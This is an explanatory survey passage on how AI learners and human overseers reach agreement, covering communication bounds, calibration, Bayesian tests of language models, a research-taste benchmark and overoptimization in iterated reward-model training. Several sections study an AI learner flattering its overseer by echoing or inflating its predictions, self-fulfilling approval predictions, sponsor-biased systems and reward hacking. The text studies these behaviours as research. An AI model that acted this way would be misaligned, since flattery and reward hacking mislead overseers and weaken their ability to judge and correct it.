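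If they exchange only recommendations, the overseer says "flag it" and the learner agrees, because 85% and 55% are both above 50%. The overseer learns nothing about b2, and further exchanges don't change this. Their decision differs from the best one in a quarter of cases. The parties can therefore agree quickly on an action without sharing the information that would have changed their minds.

### Parties with different priors

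In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how long agreement takes if the parties start with different priors and have no record of outcomes to correct them. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and a function that assigns each state a value between 0 and 1. Each agent has its own prior and makes an observation that narrows down the state. The agents agree if, for every task, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

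The agents exchange their expected values until their beliefs are consistent with some common prior, and then continue as in Aaronson's theorem. Up to a constant factor, the number of messages is at most

M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

The first term covers the messages needed to find a common prior. While the agents disagree, every N or so messages let at least one of them distinguish states it could not tell apart before. An agent can do this at most D − 1 times, so the N agents can do it fewer than ND times in all. In the worst case, the agents must share everything they know to reach a common prior.

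For two agents and one task, the expression simplifies to D + 1/(ε²δ²), up to a constant. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 40,000. If a state consists of 30 yes-or-no facts, D is about a billion, so nearly all of the total comes from the different priors. Collina and colleagues' bound has no such term, because their parties have already learned from outcomes how to correct their predictions. Their bound also grows only in proportion to the number of parties, while Nayebi's second term grows like N⁷.

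Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, adds lower bounds. For some tasks and priors, every possible protocol needs a number of bits on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

By this measure, 100 agents with 1,000 tasks need 2.5 million times as many bits as two agents with one task. In a narrower class of protocols, the agents first establish a common prior, and each bit of a message shifts beliefs only by a limited factor. For this class, the bound rises to M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν is the distance between the priors, so the dependence on D is unavoidable.

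Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values is intractable and that developers should choose a short list. The bound supports this conclusion less strongly than it may seem, because it grows only in proportion to the number of tasks and so is exponential only if the list of values is exponentially long. It also describes the hardest cases, whereas real values overlap, and learning about one often helps with another.

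The theory also assumes that each agent knows what the others could have observed in every state, and the first results assume unlimited computing power. When agents have to estimate each other's expectations by sampling, Nayebi's upper bound on the time grows exponentially with D. Even for two agents with a common prior and very loose tolerances of ε = δ = 1/2, the bound is about 10^(10^13) steps if their conversation must also be fairly hard to distinguish from one between ideal Bayesians. This is an upper bound for one protocol, so a better protocol might need far fewer steps.

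A related lower bound shows that if two agents' priors differ by a distance ν, a sampling protocol of this kind may need on the order of 1/ν samples. A difference of one in a million can take about a million samples to find. Nayebi infers from this that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" in large state spaces, meaning that checks will always miss some rare states with high losses. That seems too strong, because the bound covers only protocols that find differences by random sampling, and an overseer who suspects a particular danger can ask about it directly. Nayebi advises concentrating checks on the situations that matter most for safety. A follow-up paper from 2025 proposes a small set of values for corrigibility, roughly a system's willingness to accept correction and shutdown.

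### Deference and flattery

The learner and overseer agree fastest when one always repeats the other's prediction, but then they don't combine any of their knowledge. They agree in round 2 if the overseer does the repeating, and in round 3 if the learner does.

An overseer can satisfy conversation calibration by deferring to the learner. If the learner's opening predictions are calibrated, an overseer who copies them is also calibrated, without contributing anything. Suppose the model gives 70% to a large group of patients, and 70% of them do recover. A doctor who examined the patients instead of copying the prediction could have divided them into two halves with recovery rates of 90% and 50%. Predicting those rates would have lowered the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.17.

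The accuracy guarantee can hold despite the loss. Under the guarantee, the final predictions will be at least about as accurate as the overseer's first ones, but in this protocol the overseer first predicts after seeing the learner's prediction, so the comparison leaves out what the overseer would have predicted alone. Developers could check for the loss by having the overseer write down a prediction before seeing the learner's, and comparing both with the outcome. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) aims to limit "counterfactual harm", which occurs when the AI spoils a judgment that the human had right, rather than to reach convergence. It does this by constructing sets of possible answers.

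Observed outcomes offer better protection against flattery. If the overseer gives events a 90% chance and they happen only 60% of the time, a learner that echoes the 90% is badly calibrated, and comparing its predictions with the outcomes will reveal this. This protection disappears if the recorded outcome is the overseer's verdict. A learner could predict a 90% chance of approval, the overseer could take that as a reason to approve, and the prediction would come true because the learner had made it.

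Partial flattery can do more damage than an obvious echo. Shi and colleagues model it with the formula

reported = 1/2 + c (p − 1/2) + λ (previous − 1/2)

where p is the party's honest probability, c scales its confidence, and λ measures the pull towards the other party's previous report. Take the chain of clues again, with c = 0.8 and λ = 0.9. The overseer has said 70%, and the learner's honest answer is 55%, but it reports 72%. An overseer who expects either 55% or 85% will read this as the nearer of the two, 85%. If b3 is +1, the overseer then concludes that the program has a bug with probability 95%, when the right figure is 45%.

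An overseer who can see outcomes can correct for a learner that flatters consistently. Past cases would show that when the overseer said 70% and the learner answered 72%, the program had a bug 55% of the time, so the overseer can learn to read that 72% as 55%. Shi and colleagues prove that this recovers the honest probability in their model whenever c is above zero. If c is zero, the honest probability can't be recovered, because the report no longer depends on what the learner knows. They also tested the correction on language models that each saw a different view of the same maze and had to choose moves together. The probabilities the models stated were often no more useful to their partners than bare recommendations. After correction, the probabilities consistently led to better decisions in all the models tested.

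These methods assume that both parties are trying to predict well. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption and consider a user who consults several AI systems, each with its own aims. In their example, drug companies sponsor medical systems whose utilities include the patient's benefit but also favour the sponsor's drug. Suppose the only treatments are two drugs, one from each of two companies, and each system adds a bonus of 0.2 for its sponsor's drug. The average of the two systems' utilities adds 0.1 to both drugs, so it ranks them by their benefit to the patient alone.

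Collina and colleagues prove that if some weighted combination of the systems' utilities matches the user's in this way, competition can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned system would. In one version, the user tests every system, then relies only on the one that gives the best results. The result describes a Nash equilibrium among the systems' developers, who commit in advance to how their systems will converse.

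This helps when the systems' biases point in different directions. Biases toward flattery may not, because every developer gains if users like its system. If all the systems put some value on pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy, no average of them will remove that bias. The paper's experiments do not settle whether commercial systems share such a bias. In one, a language model produced 100 rewordings of a prompt for judging 1,000 ethical scenarios, and the best weighted combination of the resulting judgments matched the original prompt's judgments much more closely than those of any single rewording did. But rewordings of one prompt probably differ from it in more varied ways than commercial systems differ from what their users need.

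## How trained language models respond to repeated feedback

Experiments can show whether real systems meet the theorems' conditions and how quickly their errors shrink, but no finite experiment can confirm or refute a theorem about what happens as the number of verdicts goes to infinity. When a learner's predictions seem to stop improving, it may be converging slowly, or its errors may include a fixed gap that more feedback won't close. Collecting more verdicts helps distinguish the two. If errors shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of verdicts, four times as many verdicts should halve them, while a fixed gap will stay the same. Noise in the human judgments can also limit the score. If an overseer slips at random on 10% of yes-or-no verdicts, a learner that has learned the overseer's standards perfectly will still match only 90% of them.

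### Do language models update as Bayesians do?

A language model can learn from feedback through in-context learning, without any change to its weights. The developer puts earlier verdicts into the prompt, and the model predicts the next one. Several researchers had argued that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this idea on six models, including GPT-4, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*

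Their test applies to data whose order carries no information, such as tosses of a single coin. Suppose a learner that uses Laplace's rule has seen 35 approvals in 50 verdicts, so it gives the next approval a probability of 36/52. Now let it invent the next verdict by sampling from its own forecast, and update as if that verdict were real. Its new prediction is 37/53 if it invented an approval and 36/53 if it invented a rejection. The average is

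(36/52) × (37/53) + (16/52) × (36/53) = 36/52

A verdict the model invents contains no information, so on average it does not change the predictions of any Bayesian learner that treats order as irrelevant. This is called the martingale property. Falck and colleagues call violations of it "introspective hallucinations", because the model changes its prediction just by querying itself.

Each model was shown 50 tosses of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, then continued the sequence many times. These continuations were compared with those of a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, models departed from that range more often. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, but GPT-3.5 departed from the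 Bayesian forecasts in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test written in words, about patients whose chance of a disease was 70% with a symptom and 30% without it.

Some of the failures on long continuations occur because a small chance of error at each toss adds up. A model with a 1% chance of error per toss has a 22% chance of making at least one error within 25 tosses and a 63% chance within 100. For this reason, Falck and colleagues relied mostly on short continuations and removed outliers.

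Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank with more data as a Bayesian's would. If a Bayesian sees n tosses of a fair coin and repeatedly simulates n/2 more, the spread in the share of heads across simulations shrinks like 1/√n. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse than GPT-3 because of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

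They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but for merging, the failed tests show only that the model's prior depends on the order of verdicts. As Miller and Sanchirico's tables showed, any set of next-verdict probabilities corresponds to exactly one prior over streams. A language model with fixed weights supplies such probabilities for every record that fits in its prompt, so its predictions follow Bayes' rule for *some* prior.

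The merging theorem does not require a learner to pass the martingale test. If an overseer is sure that their approval rate is fixed, a learner could give half its weight to the overseer's forecast and half to the hypothesis that the rate drifts upwards. This learner would fail the test, but absolute continuity would hold, so its forecasts would merge with the overseer's. A learner that always predicts 50% passes the test but never learns anything. Absolute continuity depends on events in the infinite future, so no sample of continuations can show whether it holds.

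Later work is more favorable to the models. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that they start with biased expectations about coins but, after enough tosses, update roughly according to Bayes' rule. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) attributes violations of Bayes' rule to how models encode each item's position. On this account, a model departs from the rule for any single ordering of the data but comes close to it on average over orderings. If that is right, and the order of the verdicts is irrelevant, a developer could reduce the problem by shuffling the record several times and averaging the predictions.

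Prompt length also limits accuracy. If only the latest 1,000 verdicts fit, even an ideal estimate of a fixed 65% approval rate will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points, however long the overseer continues. If the prompt could hold every verdict, this error would keep shrinking slowly. To reduce it when the prompt is full, the developer has to store a summary of the older verdicts or train the model's weights on them.

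### Predicting one person's choices

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Linlu Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can work out what a particular person wants, which coin tosses don't show. In the experiment, a simulated traveller has fixed preferences about features of flights, such as price and number of stops. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one and then learns which one the traveller prefers.

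An ideal Bayesian assistant, which knows what kinds of preferences are possible but not which ones the traveller has, improves from round to round. Before fine-tuning, the language models mostly improved little after the first round and ended well below the Bayesian assistant. Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned models on either the traveller's actual choices or the Bayesian assistant's guesses, including the wrong ones. Training on the guesses worked better, and the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training data, such as recommending hotels.

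The Bayesian's wrong guesses make better training data than right answers. A plausible reason is that nobody can know in the first round what the traveller prefers. Training on the right answer then teaches the model to expect something the evidence does not support, whereas the Bayesian's guess always follows from the evidence so far.

Noise in human judgments can't explain why the models without fine-tuning levelled off, because the traveller was simulated and had fixed preferences. The network's capacity doesn't explain it either, since fine-tuning made the same models update much better. But five rounds are too few to tell whether the models had stopped improving or were still learning very slowly.

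Five rounds of feedback are too few for the grain-of-truth error bound to distinguish a learner that uses the feedback from one that ignores it. Suppose there are four features and five possible strengths of preference for each, which makes 625 possible travellers. If the learner starts with equal weights on all of them, and the real traveller is among them, its expected total error cannot exceed ln 625, or about 6.4 nats. A learner that ignores the feedback and gives each of the three flights a probability of one third has an error of at most ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, per round. Its total after five rounds is at most 5.5 nats, which is within the bound. Over 100 rounds, the first learner's average expected error must be below 0.065 nats per round, so a learner that was still guessing would be easy to identify.

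The experimenters also included the traveller's true preferences among the Bayesian assistant's hypotheses, which no developer can count on being able to do. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model trained to imitate this assistant would do well with a real person whose preferences fit none of the hypotheses.

### Predicting experts' judgments of research

Judging whether a research project is worth doing is much harder than choosing between flights. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton measured how well models predict the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals for 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers to score the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

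The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. The model must pick the proposal that researcher preferred. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher agreed with 77% of these preferences.

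When researchers first scored proposals written for the same question, they agreed on which of two was better only 53% of the time. This is close to chance, so without discussion and filtering there would have been almost nothing to predict. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident judgments. The discussions also showed why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Rereading can correct a misreading, but researchers who weigh these criteria differently are different overseers, and a single prediction cannot match them all.

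We can estimate how much the remaining noise matters. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and the labels and the other researchers each identify it with probability a, independently. They agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

This equals 77% when a is about 87%. A model that always identified the better proposal would then match about 87% of the labels. A model that matches 60% of them identifies the better proposal about 64% of the time. Under these assumptions, correcting for noise widens the gap between models and researchers from 17 points to 23.

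The small sample is a bigger problem. With 92 pairs, random guessing has a standard deviation of about five points, so 60% is only about two standard deviations above chance. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would have roughly an even chance of scoring that high. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that it was not just lucky. The other 18 models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Larger sets of labels would help. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals with conference reviewers' scores for soundness, enough to measure a success rate to within about three points.

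The experiment in TASTE that comes closest to the merging theorems gave every model the scoring rubric. Some runs also included examples of the researchers' judgments of other proposals.

| Model | Accuracy with rubric only | Accuracy with rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% |

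The average is 54.6% in both columns. Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that models given examples often used simple heuristics, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model can therefore see an overseer's earlier judgments and still learn little about the standard behind them. But the examples were limited and came from several researchers, so the result does not show that a long stream of one person's verdicts would fail to help.

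Some of the models' errors were systematic and would not average out over more pairs of the same kind. The rubric asked both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. But the models' explanations suggested that the question had driven 42% of their predictions when both proposals came from the same question, and 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Reversing the order of two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

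A commenter on the forum post that announced *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. Longer study might change both the labels and the models' answers.

TASTE also measures only agreement with researchers. According to Anthropic's summary, human judgment has to be the ground truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored results instead. Models designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the expert baseline and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models and tasks differ from those in TASTE, so the two results are compatible, but they suggest that a system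 can be good at research without being good at predicting which proposals researchers will prefer.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) lies between the two. It compares proposals that models wrote from the literature available in 2025 with what the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models matched the communities' broad directions but matched their concrete approaches far less well. Publications show what researchers chose to pursue and managed to get published, so a mismatch does not prove the models' ideas were worse.

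### Repeated rounds of reward-model training

In the experiments described so far, the learner's predictions did not affect which cases came up next. In training from human feedback they do, because the developer uses the reward model to change the system whose outputs people judge. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a problem called overoptimization. When the reward model stays fixed, the score it gives usually keeps rising, but the outputs improve by human standards only for a while and then often get worse.

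The obvious remedy is to repeat the process, with the developer collecting judgments of the new outputs, retraining the reward model on them and optimising again. The overseer then judges the kinds of output on which the reward model is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the reward model scores outputs too highly when they have a flaw that occurs in one in 10,000 ordinary outputs. A sample of 1,000 ordinary outputs has about a 90% chance of not containing the flaw. If optimisation makes the flaw appear in half of the outputs, a sample of ten will almost certainly contain it.

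Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated repeated training using a "gold" reward model in place of people and treating its scores as the truth. Overoptimization decreased over successive rounds as the trained reward models came closer to the gold one, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimization never disappeared.

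A gold model's judgments are consistent, so human inconsistency is not the cause. The cause may be a fixed gap between the gold model's preferences and what the reward model can represent. Experimenters generally make the gold model much larger than the reward models that learn from it, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a reward model to represent. The reward model is then misspecified by design, and as with the tired overseer, some error would remain however many judgments it was trained on. Slow convergence is also possible. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* cites an earlier finding that larger reward models and more training data both reduce the problem. Both causes probably contribute, since the benefit of size suggests misspecification and the benefit of data suggests slow convergence. An experiment could separate them by keeping the reward model's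 size fixed and greatly increasing the number of judgments in each round.

Progress can also stop because each round of optimisation changes the distribution of outputs, which doesn't happen when the learner only watches. A reward model that has become accurate on the last round's outputs may be wrong about the next round's. Merging doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the outputs that actually come up. If each round exposes new errors about as fast as the judgments correct old ones, progress stops even though the learner is still learning.

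Wolf and colleagues found that the most robust choice was to start each round from the original model instead of continuing from the latest one. Restarting discards habits that the model may have learned from an earlier, less accurate reward model. But it also leaves less room for optimisation, so the developer gives up some of the improvement from earlier rounds.
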